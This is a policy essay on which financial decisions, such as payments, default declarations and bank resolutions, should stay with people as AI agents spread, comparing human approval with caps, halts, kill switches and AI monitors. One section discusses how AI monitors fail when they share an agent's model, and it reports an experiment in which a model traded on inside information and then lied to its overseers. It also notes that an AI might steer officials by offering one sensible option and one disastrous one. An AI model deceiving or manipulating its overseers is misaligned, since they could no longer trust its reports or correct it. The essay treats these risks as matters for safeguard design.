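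Reviewers need to be able to refuse in practice as well as under the rules. EthicAI reports that the UK's data protection regulator, in draft guidance from March 2026, asks for reviewers with the authority, discretion and information to change the outcome before it takes effect. Even such a reviewer may not refuse if doing so harms their career. If a bank ranks its staff by payments checked per hour, for example, someone who spends 20 minutes phoning a recipient will look slow. The Financial Stability Board suggests measuring the quality of oversight decisions instead.

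Practice at the underlying work matters too. In the programming experiment, the seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and the six beginners fixed 17%, but people who often used AI agents did no better than those who seldom did. These results are another reason to worry that people will lose skills as AI takes over routine tasks. Participants fixed 28% of the defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their first results. The feedback may have helped, but they were also more familiar with the task by then.

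A bank could provide similar feedback by inserting fake errors, as airports do when they add images of weapons to X-ray scans of bags. Two fake payments a day would raise the share of wrong payments a reviewer sees from 0.01% to about 1%. The bank would also learn how many errors its reviewers catch, as long as the fakes resemble real ones. It would need to ensure that its software can never send the fake payments.

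### Whether the person is there to take the blame

Some critics suspect that the approver's real job is to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for an automated system's failure as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes how a person can remain responsible for a final decision while the system shapes what they pay attention to and how confident they feel. Green warned that human oversight can let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for flawed algorithms.

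This is a fair criticism of a bank that gives an employee two minutes to check each payment and then disciplines her for missing the one in 10,000 that was wrong, because managers chose the AI, the workload and the screen design, and she could change none of them.

It is less persuasive when responsibility falls on the people who made those choices. Buckley, Zetzsche and colleagues (2021), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, propose bringing people into the loop by making them personally responsible for how a firm uses AI. Firms would have to investigate an AI system before using it, be able to explain it, and set up a committee to review it. Nobody could then escape liability by arguing that the AI was a "black box" they did not understand.

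Regulators took a similar approach to Citigroup's share sale. The trader had typed the wrong number, but the FCA fined the firm £27.8 million for weaknesses such as the missing limit on the total order and badly designed warnings. The PRA, the Bank of England's banking supervisor, fined it a further £33.9 million over its trading controls (*Final Notice*, 2024). Fining the firm gives it a reason to fix the system instead of just replacing the trader.

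Fear of blame can also distort the decision. If a chief risk officer expects to lose her job for declaring a default too early but not for waiting too long, she will tend to wait. A central counterparty could reduce this pressure by promising not to punish her for a decision she made honestly and can explain, however it turns out.

EthicAI recommends that firms specify each person's purpose in the process, such as correcting errors or being accountable, before giving them authority. Accountability can be a legitimate purpose, as it is for officials who decide which creditors of a failing bank lose money. But a bank that needs a person only for accountability should not also count that person as a safeguard against errors.

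### Where approval is likely to help

Human approval can improve safety even if the approver is less accurate than the AI, as long as mistaken approvals cost much more than needless refusals. In the earlier example, the AI was wrong about one payment in 10,000, and reviewers wrongly blocked one good payment in 200. If one in 10,000 payments of £50 million is wrong and a reviewer catches 60% of the wrong ones, review prevents an average loss of £3,000 per payment, assuming the bank would recover nothing. A 20-minute review costs about £90 in staff time and interest. Even a reviewer who caught only 5% of the errors would prevent an average loss of £250 per payment.

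There is therefore a strong case for requiring human approval of very large payments to new recipients, provided the reviewer has a separate source of information. There is also a good case for requiring it for new fraud rules and for changes to an AI agent's permissions and limits. For ordinary payments and fast trading, approval adds little safety for its cost, and limits that staff cannot override would often improve safety more.

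It is harder to assess whether human approval makes declaring a default safer, because both a needless declaration and a needless delay can be very expensive. Approval improves the decision only if, when the person and the AI disagree, the person is right more often or is right in the cases where mistakes cost more. A central counterparty can help by providing time, independent information and drills, but there are too few defaults to show whether a person then does better. There are also too few failures of large banks to show this, and the case for having a person make those decisions rests more on legitimacy than on evidence that people make fewer mistakes.

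## Limits, halts and automated monitors as alternatives

If people often miss a machine's errors, it may be safer to let AI act and limit the damage it can do. Breeden leaned towards this approach in her June 2026 speech at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra. She considers it unrealistic for humans to approve every action an agent takes, and she said that more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability might be needed.

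Breeden wanted the Bank of England's market simulations to explore three possible protections. Markets might already be resilient enough, firms might build public aims into their agents' objectives, or markets might need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Seers, reporting for Reuters, described these halts as under consideration, which is a little stronger than what Breeden said. Popowicz (2026) reports in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* that by the end of September the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, had gone further and called for a kill switch. In November the Financial Policy Committee asked for more ordinary protections against misbehaving agents, including access controls, monitoring and rigorous testing, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026).

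### Caps and pre-trade checks

A cap limits the worst case without anyone having to spot an error. Suppose a bank lets an agent pay out £200 million a day, but no more than £10 million to recipients the bank has never paid before. Hackers who took over the agent could then send at most £10 million a day to new accounts, whereas a human approver who catches 80% of wrong payments could not guarantee that limit.

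The cap has to be in software that the agent cannot change. In June, members of the AI Consortium, a group from banks, technology companies and universities that advises the Bank of England and the FCA, discussed doing this with "execution boundaries", which separate a language model's reasoning from the fixed-rule software that carries out its actions. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members said that techniques for building such controls are increasingly well established, and that human approval may not be practical everywhere.

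Regulators already require similar controls on trading algorithms. A 2010 American rule requires brokers to check each order before it reaches an exchange, and to block it if it exceeds a preset credit or capital limit or if its price or size looks mistaken. EU rules that took effect in 2018 require limits on the price, value and volume of each order and on the number of messages an algorithm sends. They also require firms to have a kill function that can immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders on every exchange. The American rule does not explicitly require one, though exchanges offer them.

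Two of the EU provisions reserve a decision for people. If an algorithm repeats a strategy more than a preset number of times, the system must switch it off until a designated employee turns it back on. If a firm wants to send an order that its checks have blocked, the risk department must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it. These requirements impose little burden because the algorithm trades freely until it reaches a limit.

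Such rules work only if firms follow them. The American rule was already in force when Knight Capital's software failed in 2012, and the Securities and Exchange Commission penalised the firm for breaking it.

Caps at individual firms also do not limit the total across firms. If twenty banks use the same faulty agent and each caps it at £200 million a day, up to £4 billion could go astray in a day.

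A limit on risk, rather than on the amount invested, can even cause herding. Suppose a fund holds £1 billion of shares that typically move by 1% a day, and limits its typical daily gain or loss to £10 million. If the shares start moving by 2% a day, the fund has to sell half of them. Every fund with a similar limit has to sell at the same time, whether a person or an AI runs it.

### Pausing a market

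Circuit breakers act on the whole market, so they can respond to many firms selling at once. The table lists the main American rules and the one China briefly used.

| Rule | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| US market-wide, levels 1 and 2 | S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% below the previous close | 15-minute pause, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| US market-wide, level 3 | S&P 500 falls 20% | Trading ends for the day |
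| US price bands for large companies' shares | Price reaches 5% above or below its average over the past five minutes | No trades outside the band, and a five-minute pause if the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds |
| China, January 2016 | CSI 300 index falls or rises 5%, then 7% | 15-minute pause, then trading ends for the day |

European exchanges pause individual securities instead, so a market-wide halt would be new in the UK.

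A pause in trading gives people time to look for errors, raise cash and return as buyers. In the 2010 flash crash, futures prices began to recover after a five-second pause. But investors who expect a pause may rush to sell before it begins. China's circuit-breaker rule triggered both of its halts on its first trading day, 4 January 2016. Three days later the market closed after about 14 minutes of trading, and the regulator suspended the rule that evening. Hui Chen and colleagues have since shown in a theoretical model that a circuit breaker can make prices more volatile and so more likely to reach the threshold.

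Halts worked better in the United States, where the 7% rule stopped trading on four days in March 2020 and the decline never reached the next threshold of 13%. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm, though the exchanges were judging their own system. China's thresholds were lower and only two percentage points apart, so investors who had not sold by the first halt had good reason to sell quickly when trading resumed. They also had other reasons to sell that week, including worries about the economy. The comparison therefore gives more support for setting thresholds far apart than for avoiding halts.

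Pausing individual securities can make the funds that hold them harder to price. On 24 August 2015, American price bands caused 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds. Traders struggled to price funds whose underlying shares had stopped trading, which made it harder to bring the funds' prices back into line with the value of their holdings.

AI agents might rush towards a threshold faster than people do, because they can continuously estimate the chance of a halt. Nobody has measured this, but researchers could test it in the simulated market that the BIS and its partners are building.

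A halt that applied only to AI would also require exchanges to know which orders came from AI. EU rules already require firms to label orders from algorithms, but the label does not distinguish a language model from fixed-rule software. Business Quarter reports that firms will also need to establish which system started a transaction, for whom and with what authority.

The halt could also remove more buyers than sellers. Suppose a falling market has orders to sell 100 shares and buy 80, and AI agents account for 40 of the shares on the sell side and 60 on the buy side. Switching off the agents would leave orders to sell 60 shares and buy only 20, so prices would probably fall further.

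### Stopping an agent or a payment system

A kill switch can stop one agent without closing the market, but it does not complete the agent's unfinished trades. Suppose an agent has bought £100 million of shares and is about to sell futures to protect against a fall in their price. If the firm stops the agent before it sells the futures and the shares fall by 3%, the firm loses £3 million. Someone has to decide whether to complete the hedge, sell the shares or wait.

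Stopping a whole payment system is much more dangerous. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February record some members' concern that using a kill switch to shut off one system might impede payments across the financial system. If the £412 billion that CHAPS handles each day arrived evenly over twelve hours, a four-hour halt would delay about £137 billion. Banks waiting for that money might hold back their own payments, including margin payments to central counterparties.

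The Bank of England could deal with past faults by keeping CHAPS open late, because the payment instructions were correct. If an AI agent sent thousands of wrong instructions, the Bank and its users would first have to find out which ones to cancel.

A narrower switch would withdraw the agent's permission to send payments and leave the fixed-rule software running. For large payments this is much safer than a general halt, as long as the bank has kept the older software and enough people to handle exceptions. The consortium's June meeting also discussed having firms decide in advance which signals reveal each type of failure, what evidence they need to diagnose it, and which control they will use to contain it.

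### Delaying finality

A payment system can also allow time to catch errors by delaying when unusual transfers become final, much as UK banks already hold suspicious payments.

A theft from Bangladesh's central bank shows how much the design of the delay matters. On Thursday 4 February 2016, hackers used the bank's credentials to send the Federal Reserve Bank of New York 35 payment instructions totalling almost $1 billion. Five went through, for $101 million. An intermediary bank queried a misspelt name and recovered $20 million, but $81 million reached accounts in Manila. Friday and Saturday were the weekend in Dhaka. On Monday, Bangladesh Bank asked the bank in Manila to stop the payments, but it was a public holiday in the Philippines.

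A delay that ends automatically is useful only if someone is watching, and a 24-hour delay would probably have expired before anyone in Dhaka understood what had happened. A rule that held the money until someone at Bangladesh Bank had confirmed the payment by another route would have worked much better, but that rule is itself a reservation because it requires a person to act.

Delaying settlement is better than settling a payment and letting the payer reverse it later. Holding £50 million for a day costs about £5,500 in interest at 4% a year, and both sides know that the money has not moved. If the payment were reversible for a day, the recipient could not safely pass the money on. If the payer's bank failed during that day, its creditors might claim the money back, the risk that finality is meant to remove.

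### AI that monitors other AI

An AI monitor can check every action at machine speed, which people cannot do. *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue* (Mannix, 2026) describes a research system that "reads the mind" of agents based on language models and flags when one is about to do something risky. Other monitors read an agent's written reasoning or check only its proposed actions.

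A monitor is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose an agent gets one payment in 10,000 wrong and a monitor catches 90% of the errors. If the two fail independently, one payment in 100,000 is wrong and gets through, and a second, equally good and independent monitor reduces this to one in a million. Now suppose both monitors use the same underlying model as the agent, so they miss the same half of its errors and each catches 90% of the rest. About one payment in 18,000 is then wrong and gets through with one monitor, and about one in 20,000 with two, so the second monitor adds almost nothing.

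There is evidence that an AI monitor can share the faults of the model it checks. Shashwat Goel and colleagues found in 2025 that language models used as judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved. A monitor from a different supplier should therefore help. A fixed-rule check against a list of approved accounts may help more, because it does not interpret language and so cannot follow instructions hidden in an invoice.

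A monitor should also judge an agent by its actions rather than its explanations. In an experiment by Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues, a language model that was supposed to obey securities law and maximise profit traded on inside information, then lied about it to its overseers.

Even with a good monitor, a bank must decide how to handle flagged payments. If software blocks them automatically, some legitimate payments will be late. If an employee decides, the bank again depends on human review, though for far fewer cases.

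### Official AI and automatic lending

The most ambitious alternative is for the authorities to automate too. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, propose that authorities acquire their own AI systems and train them together. Each authority would train a model on its own confidential data and share only the resulting weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves.

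The authorities would then connect their AI to the AI systems of the firms they supervise. Their AI could query each firm's system on how it would react to, say, a 5% fall in government bond prices, calculate the combined effect on the market, and query the systems again with that result. By repeating this, it could look for the level of stress at which all the firms would sell, and test which official response would prevent the sell-off.

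Danielsson and Uthemann also propose two kinds of automatic intervention. One is a facility that lends cash or securities to banks, and perhaps to large non-banks, as soon as market indicators reach a preset level. The central bank would fix the collateral requirements in advance, to protect itself and discourage firms from taking extra risk in the expectation of a rescue. The other is a central bank AI that chooses an intervention during the crisis and carries it out, by itself or under human monitoring.

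Both are the opposite of reservation, since people would prepare and a machine would take the last step. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that waiting for human approval in a fast crisis "may even be counterproductive", because firms' AI systems consider the expected official response when they decide whether to run.

Their crisis model helps to explain this. In the earlier example, a crisis occurred whenever resilience was below 0.4. Suppose the central bank can replace the money that 10% of traders withdraw, and traders think it will act in time with probability q. The critical resilience is then 0.4 − 0.1q. It is 0.35 if officials have an even chance of acting in time, and 0.3 if lending is automatic and certain. At a resilience of 0.32, traders would therefore stay if lending were automatic but run if officials had only an even chance of acting in time. If all the traders ran, replacing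 the money of 10% of them would be too little, even if it came in time.

This is a strong argument for fast lending on terms that a board with a public mandate has approved in advance. The danger is a trigger so sensitive that the central bank lends in ordinary bad weeks, or so insensitive that the money comes too late. Traders might also push prices towards the trigger to get cheap loans.

The case for letting an AI choose the intervention is weaker, partly because Danielsson and Uthemann themselves warn that AI is least reliable in a crisis. The official AI would also depend on honest answers from firms' systems, and the insider trading experiment gives reason to doubt it would get them. Danielsson and Uthemann would answer that events may move too fast for any other response, but lending on preset terms is just as fast and does not require an AI to understand a crisis unlike any before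 it.

### Who decides to restart

In the US, 15-minute market-wide trading halts end automatically, which is reasonable when their purpose is to give investors time to think. After a fault in an AI model, an automatic restart could put the same faulty model back into operation. Someone has to find the cause, check the repair and decide whether to resume with or without the AI.

The London Metal Exchange's nickel crisis illustrates the decisions that a halt leaves open. In the early hours of 8 March 2022, the price of nickel more than doubled and passed $100,000 a tonne. The exchange had price bands, but junior staff on the night shift repeatedly widened them and then suspended them, according to the FCA, which fined the exchange £9.2 million in 2025. Senior managers later stopped trading and kept the market closed for a week. They also cancelled that morning's trades, which were worth about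 $12 billion. This saved some traders from huge losses and deprived others of their gains. Two trading firms challenged the cancellations in court and lost.

The price bands might have slowed the rise if the night staff had not been able to switch them off. An exchange could reserve that power for senior managers, with deputies on call overnight. It would have been hard to write a rule in advance for which trades should stand, because that meant choosing who would bear the losses.

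A firm can let software stop an AI agent but allow only people to restart it, since restarting is usually less urgent than stopping. A payment system must restart sooner because each hour of delay holds up billions of pounds, so it also needs named deputies and a way to run without the AI.

The table below assesses each tool against the three grounds for reservation: preventing systemic damage, keeping decisions legitimate, and preserving people's ability to take back control.

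| Tool | Systemic damage | Legitimacy | Lasting control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caps and pre-trade checks | Limit each firm's losses but not the total | Enough where losses stay with the firm that set the cap | Help only if people alone can change them |
| Circuit breakers and price bands | Slow a fall, but may hasten selling beforehand | Enough for a pause, not for cancelling trades | Little effect |
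| Kill switch for one agent | Prevents further harm but leaves unfinished business | Does not settle who bears the losses | Strong, with a tested fallback |
| Stopping a payment system | May cause the damage it is meant to prevent | Needs an accountable official | Strong, but very costly to use |
| Delayed finality | Strong against mistaken or stolen payments if someone checks them | Rarely at issue in ordinary payments | Gives people time to step in |
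| AI monitors | Strong only against errors they do not share | No help | Weak, since people depend on another AI |
| Automatic lending on preset terms | May prevent a run | Largely enough if a board with a mandate sets the terms | People can change the terms between crises |
| Crisis intervention chosen by AI | Unproven | Not enough without a law that authorises it | Weakens it |

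## How to decide which functions qualify

Caps, halts and monitors can often limit damage more cheaply than human approval. A function should therefore qualify for reservation only if it needs something these tools cannot provide.

### Six criteria for using AI

Danielsson and Uthemann propose six criteria by which a financial authority can judge whether a task suits AI:

1. **Data:** whether the AI has enough past cases to learn from, or the outcome depends on facts that no dataset contains.
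2. **Mutability:** whether the rules stay fixed or the authority changes them in response to events.
3. **Objectives:** whether the authority can give the AI clear aims and check its actions against them.
4. **Authority:** whether one official could decide alone, or a committee or several institutions must agree.
5. **Responsibility:** whether it is possible to hold particular people responsible for damage.
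6. **Consequences:** whether mistakes would be small, large but manageable, or catastrophic.

Responsibility is on the list because the usual remedies for a supervisor's mistakes work poorly on AI. An authority can retrain or dismiss a supervisor. A bank can also go to court and make the supervisor explain a decision, but an AI may be unable to explain its decision in terms a judge can follow.

Danielsson and Uthemann score seven groups of tasks.

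| Task | Data | Do the rules change? | Objectives | Who decides | Responsibility | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, compliance, consumer protection | Ample | Hardly | Clear | One authority | Mostly clear | Small |
| Routine risk management and forecasting | Ample | Hardly | Mostly clear | One authority | Clear | Moderate |
| Crime and terrorism | Limited | Hardly | Mostly clear | Several | Moderately clear | Moderate |
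| Attacks by hostile states | Limited | Fully | Complex | Several, in more than one country | Moderately clear | Very severe |
| Failure of a small bank | Limited | Partly | Clear | Mostly one | Mostly clear | Moderate |
| Failure of a large bank, severe market turmoil | Rare | Fully | Complex | Several | Often unclear | Severe |
| Global systemic crisis | Very rare or none | Fully | Complex and conflicting | Several, in more than one country | Unclear even afterwards | Very severe |

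The criteria clearly separate fraud detection from a global crisis, but they are less useful for the tasks in between. Handling a small bank's failure, for example, has clear objectives but limited data, and Danielsson and Uthemann do not specify how many poor scores should rule out AI. The scores are also their own judgements rather than measurements.

None of the criteria covers how long a decision can wait. Defence against a hostile state's cyberattack scores almost as badly as a global crisis, yet some of it has to happen within seconds. The criteria also omit whether anyone can check or reverse the result, while *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) includes both. It recommends stricter limits for irreversible tasks and suggests that software can check some results, such as a mathematical proof. It lists executing a trade as an irreversible task, but a firm can often offset a mistaken trade.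 A better criterion is therefore how much loss would remain after the firm had done what it could to correct the mistake.

A low score for AI also doesn't show that people would do better. Danielsson and Uthemann acknowledge that people, too, make more mistakes when events are rare. *Assessing Automated Administration* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) addresses this with a two-stage assessment. An agency first checks that it has adequate resources, a precise goal, and enough data resembling the cases the AI will face. If it does, it compares the AI with the people now doing the job rather than with a perfect decision-maker.

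The requirement for a precise goal is somewhat dated. It was meant for programs that optimise a mathematical formula, whereas current language models can follow written instructions. But officials who give an AI a vague goal still cannot be sure how it will trade one aim against another.

### The American test for government work

US law has long kept some work from private contractors, and the same approach could apply to AI. In a 2011 policy letter, the Office of Federal Procurement Policy told agencies to reserve "inherently governmental" functions for federal employees. A 1998 law defines these as functions "so intimately related to the public interest" that government employees must perform them.

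Some functions qualify because they exercise the state's sovereign powers, such as arresting someone. Others qualify because they involve discretion, meaning that someone commits the government to one of several courses of action and existing policy does not already limit the choice to a specified range under official oversight. A contractor may still develop options or carry out a decision, as long as an official can override the contractor.

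By this reasoning, a contractor could run a lending programme with fixed rules on who may borrow, against what collateral and at what rate, but could not decide to rescue a bank that the rules did not cover. CREST's automatic loans differ from a discretionary rescue by an AI agent in the same way.

Under this test, an agency may not hand over an inherently governmental function even to a contractor who would make better decisions than its own officials. The test is therefore a good guide to legitimacy but a poor one to safety. For example, it would not cover a commercial bank's £50 million payment, which uses no public power but can still go badly wrong.

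OFPP also describes "critical" functions, which an agency needs in order to control its own work. Contractors may perform these if the agency keeps enough skilled employees to oversee them and to continue the work if a contractor fails. A bank could treat its payment queue the same way, letting an AI agent run it while keeping a tested manual fallback.

In *Inherently Human Functions*, Rookard proposes that Congress and the executive branch create a similar category to keep certain government decisions from AI. The category would focus on functions where automation could cause people lasting harm that is hard to remedy. Rookard acknowledges that federal agencies have struggled for decades to apply the contracting test. The proposal could cover a government's decisions about how to treat a failed bank's depositors, but not a private central counterparty's decision to declare a default.

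### Splitting a function into four steps

Either test is easier to apply to one step than to a whole function. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each to a different degree. For financial decisions, a division into detecting, proposing, deciding and executing is more convenient because it separates a recommendation from the decision to follow it.

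| Step | Clearing member misses a margin call | Bank may be failing |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Notice the missed call and check for a technical fault | Track withdrawals and estimate losses |
| Proposing | Compare declaring default now with waiting | Compare a sale, temporary official control and losses for creditors |
| Deciding | Declare default or not | Choose the method and who bears the losses |
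| Executing | Hedge and auction the member's positions | Transfer accounts and pay insured depositors |

Usually only the decision itself is a candidate for reservation. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy (OFPP) divides work between contractors and federal employees in much the same way. When an agency buys something, a contractor may evaluate the bids and draft the negotiating documents, but a federal employee must judge whether the price is reasonable and award the contract.

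The steps can affect one another. An AI that detects cases may hide some from officials, so officials need random samples and objective triggers. An AI that proposes actions may leave them with little choice. Danielsson and Uthemann warn that it might present one sensible option and one disastrous one, as human advisers sometimes do. OFPP anticipated this problem with contractors and told agencies not to use them for work so close to the final product that it would effectively pre-empt the official's decision. For a bank resolution, an authority could require the AI to present at least two workable options, with the strongest case for each.

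Carrying out a decision can also involve further decisions. If the best bid for a defaulter's portfolio is £300 million below its estimated value, somebody has to decide whether to accept it or hold another auction. The central counterparty could let an AI agent accept bids within a set range and have a person decide on the rest.

### A cost comparison

Where the concern is safety, a decision qualifies for reservation if the errors that people would prevent cost more than their involvement:

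(p_AI − p_human) × L > delay cost + labour cost

Here p_AI is the chance of a serious error if the AI decides, p_human is the chance if a person decides, and L is the loss from such an error. All costs are per decision. The estimate of p_human should reflect how the reserved process would really work, with busy employees who may trust the AI too much. The estimate of p_AI should assume the AI works within its caps and other controls, because errors that an inexpensive limit would have stopped should not count in favor of reservation.

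Suppose a bank is sending £10 million to a regular recipient, and the chance of losing the whole sum is one in a million higher if an AI decides than if a person does. Reserving the decision for a person prevents an average loss of £10. But a review takes about 15 minutes and costs £22 (£12 in lost interest and £10 in staff time), so the bank should not reserve the decision. Reserving it would be worthwhile only if the AI's error rate were more than 2.2 in a million higher than the person's. The £50 million payments to new recipients discussed earlier easily qualify, because review prevents an average loss of £3,000 and costs about £90.

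Suppose that in the resolution of a large bank, an AI has an 11% chance of making a serious error and officials have a 10% chance. If an error costs £10 billion, using officials reduces the expected loss by £100 million. If involving them costs £5 million, the decision should be reserved for them.

A costly delay can reverse this result. If depositors' agents withdraw money while officials meet, and this adds £150 million to the losses, reservation costs more than the £100 million it saves. But the authority may be able to reduce the cost of the delay by using software to pause withdrawals. If the pause cost £20 million, reservation would cost £25 million in total and would again be worthwhile.

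A better AI can also reverse the result. If its error rate fell to 9%, letting officials decide would add £100 million to the average loss from errors, on top of the £5 million cost of reservation. The result can reverse even if the AI is still slightly worse than the officials. At an AI error rate of 10.04%, reservation would prevent an average loss of only £4 million, which is less than it costs.

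The comparison should also include cases that people would never have time to handle. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) shows mathematically that delegating to a capable agent with imperfect aims can be better than delegating to a perfectly aligned one with limited reach. Suppose supervisors can examine 20 banks in a weekend without mistakes, while an AI can examine 200 and misjudges ten. Reserving the examinations for people would avoid the ten mistakes but leave 180 banks unexamined.

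### What the formula leaves out

Nobody could measure the one-percentage-point difference in the bank example. Reliably distinguishing an error rate of 11% from one of 10% would take almost 15,000 decisions by each side, far more than the number of US bank failures since 2008.

For rare decisions, it is more useful to calculate the difference in error rates at which reservation breaks even. Dividing the £5 million staff cost per decision by the £10 billion cost of a serious error gives one in 2,000, so reservation is worthwhile if it prevents more than one serious error per 2,000 decisions. A difference that small could easily favour either side. Staff costs therefore hardly matter for such a decision, but the calculation does not show who should make it.

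Irreversibility may help determine which functions qualify. *Metis AI* (2026) argues that irreversible actions need a higher threshold than expected value suggests, because acting now gives up the chance to learn more first. Suppose a clearing member has missed a margin call and is 90% likely to be insolvent. Declaring a sound member in default would cost £400 million, and never declaring an insolvent one would cost £300 million. If the central counterparty must either declare default now or never do so, it should declare, at an expected cost of £40 million rather than £270 million. But if waiting an hour costs £15 million and reveals whether the member is insolvent, it should wait.

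*Metis AI* concludes that systems designed to maximise expected value will tend to commit too early. That follows only if their designers leave out the option of waiting, which an AI can consider as easily as a person can. The value of keeping options open is a better argument for reservation when nobody knows whether officials or an AI would make the better decisions. An authority that leaves a decision with officials now can still give it to an AI later, but if the AI takes over now, it may be hard to return the decision to people in ten years because few of them will have any experience of making it.

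The formula also treats each firm's loss separately. Suppose each of 20 banks has a 1% chance each year of an agent error that costs it £10 million. The average loss per bank is £100,000 a year, so no bank would pay £500,000 a year for human approval. But if all 20 use the same agent, they may make the error together and cause a £5 billion crisis. At a 1% chance each year, the average loss from such a crisis is £50 million a year. Human approval at all 20 banks would cost £10 million a year, which is worthwhile if it prevents more than a fifth of such crises. A regulator has to make this comparison, because no single bank bears the whole loss.

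The loss also depends on timing. In the 2026 lecture slides, Danielsson argues that the state of the financial system matters more than the size of the shock. In a panic, other banks may take a missing payment as a sign of insolvency rather than a technical fault. Suppose an error costs £1 million on 99 days out of 100 and £1 billion on the remaining day. The average is about £11 million, which is the right figure for random accidents. Hackers can wait for the worst day, so a bank assessing the risk of an attack should use a figure much closer to £1 billion.

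Finally, the formula doesn't account for who bears the loss. It treats a resolution that costs shareholders £10 billion as equal to one that costs depositors £10 billion. If a public authority's decision determines who pays, and no law or contract already does, officials should make that decision regardless of the formula's result, unless a legislature authorises an AI to make it. A temporary pause or a preset rule can deal with urgent cases.

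### Eight functions

The table applies these tests to eight functions. The results are judgements based on the evidence so far, and some would change if AI improved or delay became more expensive.

| Function | Should it be reserved? | What should people decide? |
|---|---|---|
| Posting a payment | No | Whether to release very large payments to new recipients |
| Ordering a settlement queue | No | The agent's limits, and whether to stop paying a bank that may be failing |
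| Blocking suspected fraud | No | Whether to release large blocked payments |
| Making a routine margin call | No | The margin model and exceptional increases |
| Declaring a clearing member in default | Yes | Whether to declare, by a fixed deadline |
| Halting trading | No | Whether to reopen after a fault, and whether to cancel trades |
| Emergency lending | Only outside preset terms | The terms, and any loan that they do not cover |
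| Resolving a failing bank | Yes | The method and who bears the losses |

**Posting a payment** is an executing step that fixed-rule software already handles. The Financial Stability Board reports that financial market infrastructures are exploring AI-driven settlement. If an infrastructure replaced its fixed rules with a language model, posting would become less predictable. The remedy would be to keep the fixed rules for the final step rather than have a person approve each entry.

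**Ordering a settlement queue** involves more judgement, but most mistakes cost little and a bank can correct them until the system closes. Delaying an average CHAPS payment, which is about £1.9 million, by an hour costs about £9 in interest. Even if an agent wrongly delayed one more payment in 100 than a person would, human approval would save about 9p per payment, while a two-minute review costs £1.30. A treasurer should still decide whether to stop paying a particular bank over doubts about its solvency, because other banks may notice and stop paying it too, which could do far more harm.

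**Blocking suspected fraud** scores best on Danielsson and Uthemann's criteria and is urgent. Suppose half of the payments that software flags are fraudulent, and the fraudulent ones average £2,000. If thieves get the money while a person reviews each payment, the average loss is £1,000 per flagged payment. If the software blocks the payments first, half the blocks are needless, and at £50 each they cost an average of £25 per flagged payment. A person should decide whether to release the largest blocked payments, and customers with smaller ones should at least be able to ask a person to reconsider.

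A routine margin call follows from a model and a contract, and both sides can check the amount. The model deserves more attention because a change to it affects every clearing member at once. International regulators found that central counterparties' initial margin requirements rose by roughly $300 billion in March 2020, when many firms were already short of cash. A committee should approve the model and any margin increase beyond what the model requires. Software could still make each call if the committee chose a model that raised margin more gradually in a crisis.

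**Declaring a clearing member in default** is the most evenly balanced case among the private functions. Suppose it happens once in ten years. Keeping three officials on call costs £900,000 over that time, and an hour's delay costs an average of £2 million beyond what the member's margin covers. If a serious mistake costs £500 million, reservation is worthwhile when people's error rate is at least about 0.6 percentage points lower than the AI's. Nobody knows whether the difference is that large, but people can phone the member or its bank to learn things that are not in the data, and the decision is very hard to reverse. Both points favour reservation for now, with the deadline and interim limits described earlier.

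**Halting trading** is different because delay is so expensive. Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute, so three minutes spent finding an authorised person would have cost it around $30 million. Software should be free to halt trading under preset rules, and officials should be able to call further halts. As the nickel crisis showed, people should decide when to reopen the market and which trades to cancel, unless the rules already settle which trades stand.

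Whether to reserve **emergency lending** for humans depends on how much the authorities have settled in advance. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) write in *How the Financial Authorities Can Respond to AI Threats to Financial Stability* that central banks prefer to keep discretion over their crisis facilities. Software can still lend on terms that the board has already approved. Officials should decide on any loan to a bank without enough good collateral, by a vote where the law requires one, because such a loan puts public money at risk and requires someone to judge whether the bank is solvent.

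Resolving a failing bank should remain with officials mainly because it determines who bears the losses. The case is weaker for a small bank with a ready buyer. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest that AI could compare ways of resolving a bank and find the cheapest. If the law already requires the cheapest method and ranks the creditors, officials have little left to decide. A legislature could reasonably let an AI choose the buyer of a small bank once the AI had a good record. This would be harder to justify for a large bank, because the aims of the resolution may change over a weekend.

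### Who should keep the list

Legislatures should decide which public powers to reserve for people, because only they can settle who may impose losses on others. Central counterparties and payment systems should list their reserved functions in their rulebooks, which the supervisor can review. A regulator should set any threshold for large payments so that competing banks face the same rule. Each bank could reserve further decisions for its own staff.

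A bank should not be free to shorten the common list, because it gains from faster decisions but does not bear all the damage they can cause. Regulators have the opposite bias, because they get blamed for an accident that human approval might have prevented but seldom for years of unnecessary reviews. A rule that reserves a function for humans on safety grounds should therefore expire after, say, three years unless the regulator publishes a new comparison of its benefits and drawbacks.

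Rookard proposes that those most affected by automation help decide the details of the law on inherently human functions. In finance, this would mean consulting depositors, small banks and the companies that rely on payment systems, as well as the large firms that build AI agents. Rookard also wants agencies' inspectors general and ombuds offices to enforce the law, and people directly harmed to have the right to sue.

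Lawsuits would be of limited use for settled payments, because cancelling a payment that no authorised person had approved would undermine finality. The payment should stand and the bank should pay a penalty. It is better for the bank's software to prevent the breach by refusing to send a reserved payment without the authorised person's credentials, which the AI agent must not be able to use.

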